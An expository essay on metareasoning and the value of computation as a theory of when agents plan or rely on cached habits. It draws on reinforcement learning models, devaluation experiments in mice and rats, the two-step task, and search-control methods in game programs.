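# Value of computation and metareasoning as a theory of when agents plan

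## Planning, cached behavior and the question of when to plan

Planning means choosing an action by working out what it is likely to lead to. It takes time and attention, and people, animals and machines often rely instead on what they have retained from past experience, such as a stored estimate of how good an action is, a practised response or a routine. Metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act, suggests one way to decide between the two. An agent should plan when the expected improvement in its decision is greater than what it loses by spending time and attention on the computation. This difference is called the value of computation.

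A commuter has driven home by the same road for years. Tonight a parcel is waiting at a depot across town, and the commuter knows this but still turns for home at the usual junction. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) uses a similar case, an errand on the way back from work. To plan, the commuter would have had to recall the depot, picture the roads and pick the one that goes there. The turn for home looks like cached behavior, meaning action driven by a stored value, response or routine rather than worked out afresh. It may also be a habit, a narrower term for a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome.

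One wrong turn doesn't show that the commuter acted out of habit, though. The commuter may have forgotten the parcel and planned the drive home, or may have decided that the parcel could wait. Telling these explanations apart requires a precise account of both planning and cached behavior, and then an experiment.

### Stored values and computed values

The exact account comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent learns from reward which actions to take. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs two reinforcement learning methods in parallel, one model-free and one model-based.

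A model-free learner keeps a single number for each action in each situation, its estimate Q of all the reward that will eventually follow. After acting, it compares what it got with what it expected. The gap is the prediction error, and the learner moves Q a fraction of the way toward closing it:

Q ← Q + α (r + Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, Q′ is the stored value of whatever comes next, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose the commuter's stored value for turning left, toward home, is 0.80, an evening at home is worth 1, and α is 0.1. Nothing follows arrival, so Q′ is zero. Another drive home gives a prediction error of 0.20 and raises the stored value to 0.82.

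The parcel arrives at the depot, and getting home without it is now worth nothing. At the junction, the stored value of turning towards home is still 0.82 because no prediction error has yet occurred. It falls to 0.738 only after the commuter drives home without the parcel. If turning right has a stored value of 0.10, the commuter would need to make twenty such drives in a row before turning right had the higher value.

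The learner cannot simply correct the stored value on hearing about the parcel, as Drummond and Niv (2024) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. The value is a sum over everything the agent expects later, and the learner keeps no breakdown of that sum, so it cannot find and remove the part that came from getting home.

Model-based control, the formal counterpart of planning, starts from an internal model of which situations each action leads to, how often, and what each situation is worth now. Suppose that a commuter who turns left ends up at home nine times in ten and at the depot once, because of a diversion, while turning right leads to the depot nine times in ten and home once. On an ordinary evening, home is worth 1 and the depot 0, so the left turn has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the right turn 0.1. If the depot is worth 1 and home 0 tonight, the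 same calculation gives 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, so the commuter's choice changes to the right turn before any driving.

Planning is flexible, but it gets harder as the route gets longer. Ten junctions with two exits each make 1,024 routes, and small errors in the model accumulate with every step the planner simulates. Looking up a stored number takes almost no computation, regardless of the route's length.

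An agent can also combine the two methods. In Drummond and Niv's example, a chess player searches a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting positions by experience instead of playing every line to the end. An agent can also plan before it has to act. In an architecture called Dyna, the agent replays past situations in spare moments, simulates what would follow, and updates its stored values as if the simulated events had happened. It can then act on a cached value and still respond to a change it has never met in practice, provided it has had time to run these simulations. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) test Dyna on people in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*.

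### The outcome devaluation test

Psychologists had a laboratory version of the commuter's evening long before the formal theory. It changes only the value of the result, keeping the action and the surroundings the same. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment of this kind.

The experimenters first trained thirsty mice to press a lever for drops of a diluted nutrition drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. Initially, every press delivered a drop. Once a mouse had made 50 presses in an hour on two consecutive days, it moved to a schedule on which a press delivered a drop only after an unpredictable wait, which averaged 15 seconds at first and 30 seconds later. To vary how much practice the mice had, the experimenters kept one group on the 30-second schedule for two days and the other for seven.

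The experimenters then devalued the flavor the mouse had been working for by letting it drink as much of that flavor as it wanted for 45 minutes, away from the lever. On a separate control day, the mouse drank its fill of the other flavor, which made it just as full but did not devalue the training flavor. Other laboratories make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, usually through an injection of lithium chloride.

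The test followed immediately. The mouse had the lever for ten minutes, and no press earned anything. The measure is presses on the devalued day as a share of presses on both days. A share of one half means devaluation made no difference.

The experimenter withholds the reward so that the test can distinguish a planner from a model-free animal. If presses still produced chocolate, the sated mouse would taste a drink it no longer wanted right after pressing, and the resulting negative prediction error would lower the stored value of pressing. A model-free animal would then slow down too. Gershman and colleagues make the same point about a 1982 experiment by Adams, in which rats fell ill after eating sugar but never after pressing the lever, so nothing had happened that could lower a stored value for pressing. Pressing still fades during any such test because each unrewarded press is a small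 disappointment. That is one reason to keep the test short and to compare it with a control day on which the same fading occurs.

An animal that presses less on the devalued day must have put together two facts that it learned apart: pressing brings chocolate, and chocolate is no longer worth the trouble. Psychologists call such behavior goal-directed. When the animal presses just as much on both days, they conclude that the current value of the outcome played no part, and they call the behavior habitual. (Rats with moderate training usually slow down, and heavily trained ones often do not.)

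The second conclusion is less secure than the first because it rests on finding no difference, and the devaluation may not have worked. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* checked for this by offering the rats both foods after the lever test and measuring how much of each they ate. Even if the devaluation worked, an animal could keep pressing because of a cached value, a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it that involves no value, or planning with an out-of-date model.

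### The two-step task

A devaluation test changes the value of an outcome once and yields one comparison. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task for people in which the values keep changing, so nearly every choice gives a little information about how the person made it.

Each of the 201 trials has two steps. The participant first picks one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen the remaining 30%. The second screen offers another pair of options, and the chosen one either pays money or pays nothing. The four options' chances of paying drift slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning them.

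Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free learning from planning. Suppose symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, while symbol B has the reverse probabilities. A participant picks A, lands on blue and wins. Model-free learning strengthens A because a reward followed it. A planner favors B because it is more likely to lead back to blue. If the best option on blue now looks worth 0.6 and the best on pink 0.5, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

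| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeat first choice | Repeat first choice |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat first choice | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat first choice |

The 17 participants showed both patterns. Reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition, but the kind of transition also affected whether they repeated it.

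In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated the original task with agents ranging from purely model-free to purely model-based, and found that the planners earned no more than the others. The options' chances of paying out are too similar and change too slowly for planning to help. Rare transitions lead well-planned choices to the wrong screen, a good option on either second screen makes up for a poor first choice, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of an option's true worth. This flaw matters for any cost-benefit theory, because someone who weighed effort against reward would have no reason to plan harder on this task, however much money was at stake.

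Their replacement task removes all five weaknesses. Each trial begins at random in one of two starting states, each with its own pair of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a purple one. Each planet has a single payoff, which drifts between −4 and +5 points, and there is no second choice. What a participant learns in one starting state therefore applies to the other, but transferring it requires a model of where the ships go. If a participant has just won 5 points on the red planet with a ship from the first pair, and the next trial offers the second pair, a planner immediately chooses the ship that flies to the red planet. A model-free learner stores a separate value for each of the four ships, so the win doesn't change its values for the two now on the screen.

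Across the simulations, the changes made the link between planning and earnings about 230 times stronger. The strength of that link still depends on the order of trials. In simulations from *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), earnings rose with planning when the starting pair changed on 80% of trials (correlation 0.17), but hardly at all when it stayed the same on 80% (0.04).

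### Estimating the planning weight

Counting repeats and switches gives a rough picture in the original task and a poorer one in the later version. There, a model-free learner can look like a planner, because a planet that pays well for a long stretch raises the stored values of both ships that fly to it. Researchers therefore fit a model to the whole run of choices. The model computes a model-based and a model-free value for each first-step option and blends them:

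Q_net = w × Q_MB + (1 − w) × Q_MF

The planning weight w runs from 0, purely model-free, to 1, purely model-based. A second equation turns the blended values into the probability of choosing option a:

P(a) = exp(β Q_net(a)) / Σ exp(β Q_net(a′))

The sum runs over all the options, and β sets how reliably the person takes the better one. In the example above, A had a model-based value of 0.53 and B 0.57. If their model-free values are 0.60 and 0.50 and β is 5, the probability of choosing A is 62% when w is 0 and 45% when w is 1. A single choice is therefore weak evidence about w, but the evidence accumulates over a couple of hundred choices. The fitting program searches for the values of w, the learning rate and the other parameters that make the person's actual sequence of choices most probable.

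The median w for the original 17 participants was 0.39, with the middle half between 0.29 and 0.59. Later papers refined the method. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, for example, adds terms for simply repeating a choice or a key press, restarts the search 100 times per person to avoid settling on a poor fit, and estimates separate weights for low-stakes and high-stakes trials, where the stakes are the multiplier on a trial's rewards.

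Kool and colleagues simulated choices from 200 artificial agents with known values of w, then estimated w from those choices. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.68, which is good enough for comparing groups or conditions but rather weak for judging one person.

A deeper worry is that a low w may not indicate model-free learning. The fitted w measures how closely a person's choices resemble those of a planner who understands the rules, so a confused planner also scores low. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants fuller instructions and found that their choices were mostly model-based, with little model-free influence. They suggest in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can produce the mixed pattern without any model-free learning.

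### Four views of what decides

There are four competing views of what determines whether an agent plans or relies on cached behavior. On the value-of-computation view, agents plan when the expected gain outweighs the time and effort required. On the reliability view, which Daw, Niv and Dayan put forward, the brain acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain, the stored one or the computed one. On a third view, agents learn when to think from the situations in which thinking has helped before. On a fourth, old behavior outlasts a change of goal for reasons that have little to do with saving effort, such as a strong stimulus-triggered response or a wrong picture of the task. The views differ on the effect of stakes, because multiplying every reward by ten raises the possible gain from planning but doesn't change which estimate is more reliable. They also differ on whether thinking has an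 intrinsic cost, which remains even when there is nothing else to do, or only an opportunity cost, the reward that the same time and capacity could have earned elsewhere. Another difference is whether a rule for when to think, learned in one setting, carries over to an unfamiliar one and misfires there. Finally, the views give incompatible explanations of why an animal keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. On the first view it is saving effort, on the second it has misplaced confidence in a stored value, on the third it is applying a learned rule too widely, and on the fourth it is responding without weighing effort at all.

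## The view that agents plan when computation is worth its cost

The value-of-computation view began as advice to people building machines. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a theory of rational choice should account for the cost of inference, and in 1968 Good suggested controlling a chess program's search on that principle. Good called rationality that accounts for the cost of reasoning Type II, and the classical kind that ignores it Type I. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson pointed out, also in 1968, that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem. Matheson took the solution from an existing theory of the value of information.

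Working programs followed in the late 1980s. At Stanford, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) defined the expected value of computation in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. They score an agent's situation as the value of the action it would take now minus the cost of the reasoning it has done. The expected value of computation is the expected change in that score from further reasoning. The agent keeps reasoning while this value is positive and acts once it is not.

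Their illustration is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer assistant must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Ventilating her needlessly could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, but delay could lead to cardiac arrest. The assistant computes the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables. Its algorithm produces upper and lower bounds on that probability and narrows the gap between them as it runs. In a typical run, the gap halved every 36 seconds.

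Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability exceeds 0.3, and after 72 seconds the bounds stand at 0.45 and 0.70. The exact probability is still uncertain, but every value between the bounds leads to the same recommendation, so further computing would only delay the patient's treatment. In the sample cases that Horvitz and colleagues tried, the decision could become clear well before the calculation finished.

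Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, working in the same years, treated computations as actions. A step of search changes nothing outside the agent, so it has value only if it leads the agent to act better in the world. The agent can estimate that value as it would for any other action. Russell later explained in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* that a chess player gains nothing by working out how to win after a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. Russell and Wefald used the method to control search in Othello, with encouraging results.

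### The formula and a worked example

In the simplest case the agent performs one computation and then acts. The value of computation is then

VOC(c, b) = E[max_a U(a, b′)] − max_a U(a, b) − cost(c)

Here c is the computation, b is what the agent believes beforehand and b′ is what it will believe afterwards. U(a, b) is the expected worth of action a given beliefs b, and max_a selects the best action. Since the agent doesn't yet know the result of c, E averages over the possible results, weighted by their probability. The first term minus the second is the benefit of the computation, and subtracting the cost gives the computation's value.

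On an ordinary evening, the commuter has no parcel waiting and the goal is to get home. Route A, the usual road, is worth 10. Route B crosses a lifting bridge, and is worth 18 if the bridge will be down and 5.5 if it will be up. The commuter remembers the bridge's timetable and could work out which it will be, but hasn't, and gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of being down. That makes Route B worth 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 8 on average, so a commuter who doesn't plan takes Route A.

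Planning changes the choice only if the bridge is down, in which case the commuter gets 18 instead of 10. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (18 − 10) = 1.6. If working through the timetable costs 2, its net value is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and the commuter does better to drive home the usual way without planning.

If the payoffs are five times larger, route A is worth 50, B is worth 90 or 27.5, and the benefit of planning rises to 0.2 × (90 − 50) = 8. Planning still costs 2, so its net value is 6. It breaks even when the payoffs are 1.25 times the original. The view therefore predicts that people plan more when more is at stake, provided the cost of planning stays the same. If the cost is what the commuter could have earned with the same effort elsewhere, and those earnings also rise fivefold, planning costs 10, which is more than its benefit of 8.

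If B were instead worth only 9 even with the bridge down, it could never beat A, and the commuter would take A whatever the timetable showed. Checking the timetable would then have no benefit, even if the payoffs rose fivefold or a thousandfold. On this view, high stakes are a reason to plan only when planning might change the choice.

The calculation uses the agent's own expectations about what planning would reveal, and these may be wrong. A commuter who thought the bridge had only a 0.02 chance of being down would estimate the benefit of planning at 0.16, or 0.8 if the stakes were five times higher, and would not plan in either case. If the bridge is in fact down, the commuter loses a good deal by not planning, but still weighed the costs and benefits correctly given that estimate.

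### Thinking in more than one step

Real planning takes many computations, and after each one the agent can stop or continue. Hay and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In their metalevel version, the states are the agent's beliefs rather than situations in the world. The agent can either perform a computation or stop thinking and act. Each computation brings a reward of −c, its cost, and stopping brings the expected value of whichever real action then looks best. A rule for when to think is a policy for this process, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

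Suppose an agent judges an action by simulating it, and each simulation either succeeds or fails. If the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely, then after s successes in n simulations its estimate of the rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is also the probability that the next simulation succeeds, so the agent can work out how likely each change in its beliefs is before running any simulations.

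The best policy for such a process is usually too hard to compute, so Russell and Wefald assessed each computation as if it were the last, as the formula above does. But changing a decision often takes more than one computation, and a one-step estimate then misses the benefit altogether.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how large the error from looking only one step ahead can be. An emergency manager must decide whether to evacuate a city in a tornado's path. Evacuating costs 1, and leaving people in a city that the tornado hits costs 20. Before any simulation, the chance of serious damage is 0.1, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. One simulation that shows no damage lowers the chance to 0.05, which makes the expected cost of staying 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as evacuating. A simulation that shows damage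 strengthens the case for evacuating. A single simulation therefore has no benefit, and a manager who looks one step ahead will never run one, however little computation it takes.

Running two simulations has a benefit, even though neither would have any alone. The probability that neither shows damage is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In that case, the chance of damage falls to one in thirty and the expected loss from staying is 0.67, so the manager saves 0.33 by not evacuating. The expected benefit of the pair is therefore 0.855 × 0.33, or about 0.28.

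The one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever it recommends computing, the best policy computes too. The rule makes no mistakes when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

They also proved that the average number of computations an optimal agent performs can't exceed the benefit of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. The commuter's benefit from knowing everything about the bridge is 1.6, so if working it out took many steps costing 0.1 each, an optimal commuter would take at most 16 on average.

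That is only an average, and the computation an optimal agent uses on a decision will sometimes cost more than the decision is worth. For example, an agent might choose between an action that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. If the cost of each simulation is low enough, the best policy is to keep simulating the second action until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. A success followed by a failure returns the agent to the beliefs it started with, so it has the same reasons to continue, regardless of how much computation it has already used. A long run of such reversals is unlikely but possible, so an agent that deliberates at length over a small choice may still be following the best policy.

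Another of their results is that the value of thinking about an option depends on the alternatives. For example, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. If these are the only options and the agent will examine just one, it should examine the first. It would choose the second by default, and only learning that the first is worth 1.5 would change its choice. If a fallback worth 1 is also available, the agent should examine the second option instead, because doing so has an expected benefit of 0.375, compared with 0.25 for examining the first.

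### Controlling tree search

Researchers tested the theory most thoroughly in game-playing programs. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program simulates many continuations from the current position, stores the positions it visits in a tree with their average results, and then makes the move that looks best. It has to decide which line to simulate next. The usual rule, UCT, scores each move by its average result so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and picks the move with the highest score.

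UCT comes from the mathematics of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which pays best. Hay and colleagues object that a program choosing what to simulate faces a different problem, because each pull of a bad machine costs the gambler money, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT therefore tends to avoid simulating moves that look poor, even when another simulation might change the decision. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for a gambler who plays forever.

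Their alternative method estimates the value of further simulations at the current position and uses UCT deeper in the tree. When the estimate for every available move falls below a threshold, the program makes its move and saves the unused simulations for later turns. They added this method to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against the UCT version on a 9×9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting. At 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of games.

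The cost of a simulation here is its opportunity cost, or what it would be worth on a later move. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately, so they tried a range of thresholds and kept one that led to wins. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early produces bad moves when there are few simulations, and saving simulations for later adds little when there are very many. The result therefore supports the stopping rule as an engineering method, with the cost fitted by trial and error.

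Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, address the further complication that an agent can think again after its first move. In their example, you choose between a room with two boxes and a room with five, where each box holds an unknown sum drawn from the same distribution. You may keep the contents of only one box. The rooms are equally good if you must choose a box without looking, but the room with five is better if you can look into the boxes once you are inside. If each box holds 0 or 10 with equal probability, choosing without looking is worth 5 on average in either room, while looking first raises the average to 7.5 in the small room and about 9.7 in the large one.

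The static value of an action assumes that the agent will do no further thinking, while its dynamic value assumes unlimited further thinking. An agent that will do a limited amount should value the action somewhere between the two. Each kind of value gives its own measure of a computation's worth before subtracting its cost, and the program always runs the computation that scores highest.

In tests on a 4×4 peg solitaire board, the static version left the fewest pegs when the program could run only a few simulations. With more simulations, the dynamic version matched the best existing method and outperformed the others. On artificial decision trees with 128 end points, the static version outperformed every other method when the end points' values were related, and tied with one of the other methods when the values were unrelated. But Sezener and Dayan say that these measures take a lot of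 computation, and may be worth using only when the simulations do too.

### Learning what a computation is worth

An agent can also learn to estimate the value of a computation from practice. Callaway and colleagues start from the fact that the true benefit of a computation has a floor and a ceiling. It is at least the benefit of performing that computation and then acting, and at most the benefit of learning everything. Both ends are far easier to calculate than the quantity between them. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value as a weighted mixture:

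VOC ≈ w₁ VOI₁ + w₂ VPI + w₃ VPI_sub − w₄ cost

VOI₁ is the one-step benefit, and VPI is the benefit of perfect information. VPI_sub is the benefit of perfect information about only the facts the computation bears on, which in the tornado problem means the fate of one city. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth can exceed 1, because starting on a line of thought usually commits the agent to more computation. Because there are so few weights to set, the program can find good ones by trying some, recording how well the resulting policy does, and using the record to choose which to try next.

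The learned policies were nearly optimal. When picking among two to five options by simulation, they earned 0.654 per decision after costs, compared with 0.660 for the optimal policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule. An agent that always thought for as long as it could earned 0.20. A general-purpose deep learning system earned 0.58, despite far more training.

On planning problems laid out as branching trees, the method reached 98% of the optimum where Callaway and colleagues could calculate it. For larger trees, that calculation would have taken more than six hours. Averaged over trees of every size, the method scored 0.39 per move, compared with 0.31 for the one-step rule. Unlimited deliberation lost 1.74 per move, because the agent examined every branch and each examination lowered its score.

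The mixture can be compared with the exact value of computation in a simpler problem, deciding when to stop gathering evidence. When the penalty for each computation was small, the mixture put most of its weight on the benefit of perfect information. When the penalty was large, the one-step benefit alone was enough, which makes sense for an agent that can justify only one computation.

These problems are small, and the method assumes the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work. The time needed to calculate the benefit of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people, too, learn to predict the value of thinking from features of the task. This idea has since developed into a rival account of when agents plan.

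### The cost of deciding whether to think

One objection to this view is that working out whether a computation is worthwhile is itself a computation, which also takes time and effort. If the commuter must calculate the value of planning before planning, they should presumably first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues make the objection precise in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015). Their example is a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches, where every second of planning uses power and lets the storm get closer. They prove that choosing optimally between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original. The extra work is still too much to ignore, so the rover must divide its time between planning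 and deciding whether to plan. How to divide that time is a new decision problem, which leads to another in turn.

A worse difficulty is that setting up the problem exactly requires knowing what the rover's planner would output after each further step. The rover may be able to find this out only by running the planner to the end, and by then it would already have done the planning it was supposed to evaluate.

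Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, treats the regress as a paradox about rational choice in general. The paper reviews standard responses, including requiring less of a rational agent and judging behavior indirectly, by whether the deliberation that produced it was rational. Computer scientists have arrived at practical counterparts of both.

The modest reply is to approximate. Lin and colleagues have the agent assume that it will never think again after the current step, estimate the gain from that step alone, and repeat the estimate at every opportunity. Like the one-step rule, this method tends to stop early, though the agent can reconsider at its next move. It needs no third level of reasoning if the estimate takes so little computation that the effort hardly matters, which depends on the problem. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*,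 found with a program called Protos that using some of the limited computation available to decide how best to reason could improve the result enough to justify the computation used.

An agent can also do much of its metareasoning in advance. Horvitz and colleagues proposed that a program use its idle time to measure how quickly its algorithms converge and store the results, so that under time pressure it only has to look up how much another minute is likely to help. Russell and Wefald also worked out parts of the metareasoning beforehand. The weights in Bayesian metalevel policy search are another compiled rule, and Callaway and colleagues tested whether this rule was worth the time it takes to apply. In their test, a manager had 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, with each simulation taking between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation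 took one to three milliseconds. Even when they allowed more than a thousand times as long for each choice, the manager lost time for at most one simulation and made better final decisions than by spreading the simulations evenly over the cities.

That case is favorable because the choice takes very little computation and the computations it is about take a great deal, and it leaves out the time spent on training. It does show that the regress is no obstacle in practice when deciding whether to compute takes far less computation than the computing itself. For a choice as small as which way to turn at a junction, deciding whether to plan could take nearly as much computation as planning, or just as much, and a simple standing rule may do better than any estimate made on the spot. The drawback of a compiled rule is that the agent applies it without checking whether it still fits the circumstances.

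### From the best computation to the best program

Russell came to think that the theory optimized the wrong thing. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), use Good's chess program as their example. Suppose the program has a time limit for each move. Type II rationality requires it to carry out whichever sequence of search steps leads to the best move, out of all the sequences that would finish in time. Finding that sequence can be much harder than the search itself. Good had proposed a simple, nearly practical procedure for controlling the search, but it was far from optimal. Judged on a single move, a program that uses this procedure fails the Type II standard because it could have chosen a better sequence, however hard that sequence was to find.

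Russell and Subramanian proposed to judge the program instead. A machine of finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so one or more of them will do best on average across the situations the machine will meet. They call such a program bounded optimal. It can include whatever amount of metareasoning gives the best average performance, and it doesn't have to justify its stopping rule each time it uses it. The regress ends because the optimization runs over whole programs, and a program's score already includes all the time it spends on reasoning of any kind.

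A designer still has to find the best program, which can be extremely hard. Russell and Subramanian found it for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. Russell kept metareasoning as a technique, and *Defining Intelligence* lists it with bounded optimality among the contributions of that period that Russell is most proud of. But Russell gave up the idea that a limited agent has a rational action, or a rational amount of thought, in each case. On this view, an agent can only have a better or worse design for the range of cases it will face.

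Moving to bounded optimality makes the view more plausible as an account of people and animals, who clearly don't solve a metalevel decision process before every choice, but it also makes the view harder to test. If agents weighed each computation exactly, a commuter who failed to plan when planning was plainly worth its cost would count against the theory. A bounded-optimal commuter may fail in that case and still have the best design overall. Russell observes that, with enough assumptions, one can show that supposed human errors come from a well-designed program running on limited hardware. A defender could use such assumptions to explain away almost any result, unless the experimenter specifies beforehand the cost of computation and the situations the design is meant to suit.

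## Models of how brains choose between habit and planning

Researchers have proposed several standing rules that brains might use to decide when to plan. These are rules for metacontrol, the process that sets how much behavior depends on planning and how much on cached values. The proposals differ mainly in what the brain has to work out before it chooses. The oldest, the reliability view, has no term for effort.

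### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

In the 2005 model of Daw and colleagues, each system holds a probability distribution over an action's value instead of a single number. The variance σ² of that distribution measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. For each action a in situation s, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance:

Q(s, a) = Q_tree(s, a) if σ²_tree < σ²_cache, and Q_cache(s, a) otherwise

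"Tree" stands for the planner, which searches a branching tree of possible futures, and "cache" stands for the model-free learner. Variance here measures the animal's uncertainty about an action's value, not the randomness of individual rewards. If a lever gives a reward half the time and the animal knows those odds exactly, it is certain of the lever's value.

Suppose a rat must press a lever to drop food into a tray and then go to the tray to eat. After its first meal, the cached value of going to the tray rises. The cached value of pressing the lever rises only on later trials, because its first update used the cached value of going to the tray, which was still low. The planner has learned two links, from lever to tray and from tray to food, and can combine them immediately. It learns more from the same few trials, so early in training its estimate has the lower variance and the rat plans.

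After long training, the cache has the lower variance. Neither variance falls to zero, because both systems discount old evidence in case the task changes. But the planner has another source of error. No brain can search a large tree completely, so it skips branches, and Daw and colleagues model the resulting inaccuracy as noise that builds up with every step of search. Practice doesn't remove this noise, and looking up a cached value adds none. Suppose that after a few meals the variance is 0.02 for the planner and 0.04 for the cache. After a hundred meals, it might be 0.010 for the planner, with more than half of that coming from search noise, and 0.007 for the cache. The rat now acts on the cached value, so devaluing the food no longer changes how much it presses.

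The same reasoning accounts for two exceptions to the effect of overtraining. The first is going to the tray, which is only one step from the food, so evaluating it takes less search and the planner's estimate stays more certain than the cache's. Overtrained rats visit the tray less after devaluation, although in the main experiment the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of animals. The second exception occurs when a rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. Its experience is spread over more actions, which hurts the cache more than the planner because the cache needs more data. Rats in such experiments stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, and the simulations reproduced this too.

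The search noise represents everything that limits planning, including time, memory and energy. Daw and colleagues mention in their discussion that a brain could weigh the time or calories of further search against its benefit, but the model they simulated has no such step. In the model, the brain must finish both calculations before it can compare their variances, so relying on the cache saves no effort. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, point out that this makes it hard to see why a habit system would have evolved.

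There is also behavioral evidence against constant planning. At a fork in a maze, rats sometimes pause and look down one arm and then the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, and many interpret it as planning. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* objects that if the habit and planning systems were both always running, rats should do this on every trial. Instead, they do it less as training goes on.

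### Weighing better information against lost time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put the cost of planning into the rule itself. The brain first consults only the cache, which again stores a distribution for each action, and asks how much it would gain from knowing an action's true value. Let a₁ be the action with the highest cached average and a₂ the runner-up. The gain from learning that action a is really worth x is

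G(a, x) = Q(a₂) − x, if a is a₁ and x < Q(a₂)

G(a, x) = x − Q(a₁), if a is not a₁ and x > Q(a₁)

G(a, x) = 0 otherwise

In the first case the favorite turns out to be worse than the runner-up, and in the second another action turns out to be better than the favorite. Nothing else would change the choice. Averaging G over the cached distribution gives the value of perfect information, VPI(a). The brain plans when

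VPI(a) > R̄ τ

where τ is the time that planning takes and R̄ is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time. The right-hand side is an opportunity cost. The animal keeps R̄ up to date by moving it a small fraction η of the way toward each new reward r, so that R̄ ← (1 − η)R̄ + ηr.

The threshold comes from asking when a delay is worth accepting. Let V be the value of all future reward if the animal acts on its cached values at once. Planning raises this to V + VPI but postpones it by τ. If γ is the discount factor, the rate at which delayed rewards lose value, planning pays when

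γ^τ (V + VPI) > V

If an animal earns an average reward of R̄ per second in a repeating task, the discounted value of its future rewards, V, is about R̄/(1 − γ). When γ is close to 1, delaying those rewards by τ seconds reduces V by about R̄τ. For example, if γ is 0.99 per second and R̄ is 0.1 pellets per second, V is 10 pellets. A delay of 0.2 seconds then reduces V by 0.0201 pellets, close to the 0.02 given by R̄τ.

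For bell-shaped distributions VPI has a simple formula. If Δ is the gap between the averages of the two actions and σ is the standard deviation of the one in question, then

VPI = σ φ(Δ/σ) − Δ [1 − Φ(Δ/σ)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left. Suppose a rat can press the lever or go straight to the empty tray, and planning takes 0.2 seconds. The numbers below are invented, but the direction of each change follows from the model.

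| | Early in training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between cached values, Δ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Uncertainty of each value, σ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.040 | 0.0008 |
| Pellets earned per second, R̄ | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Cost of planning, R̄τ | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rule's verdict | Plan | Use cached value |

Training changes both sides of the inequality. The cached values become more precise and move apart, so better information is less likely to change the choice. The rat also earns food faster, so it gives up more food for each moment it spends thinking. In this example the first effect would be enough on its own, since 0.0008 is below even the original cost of 0.02.

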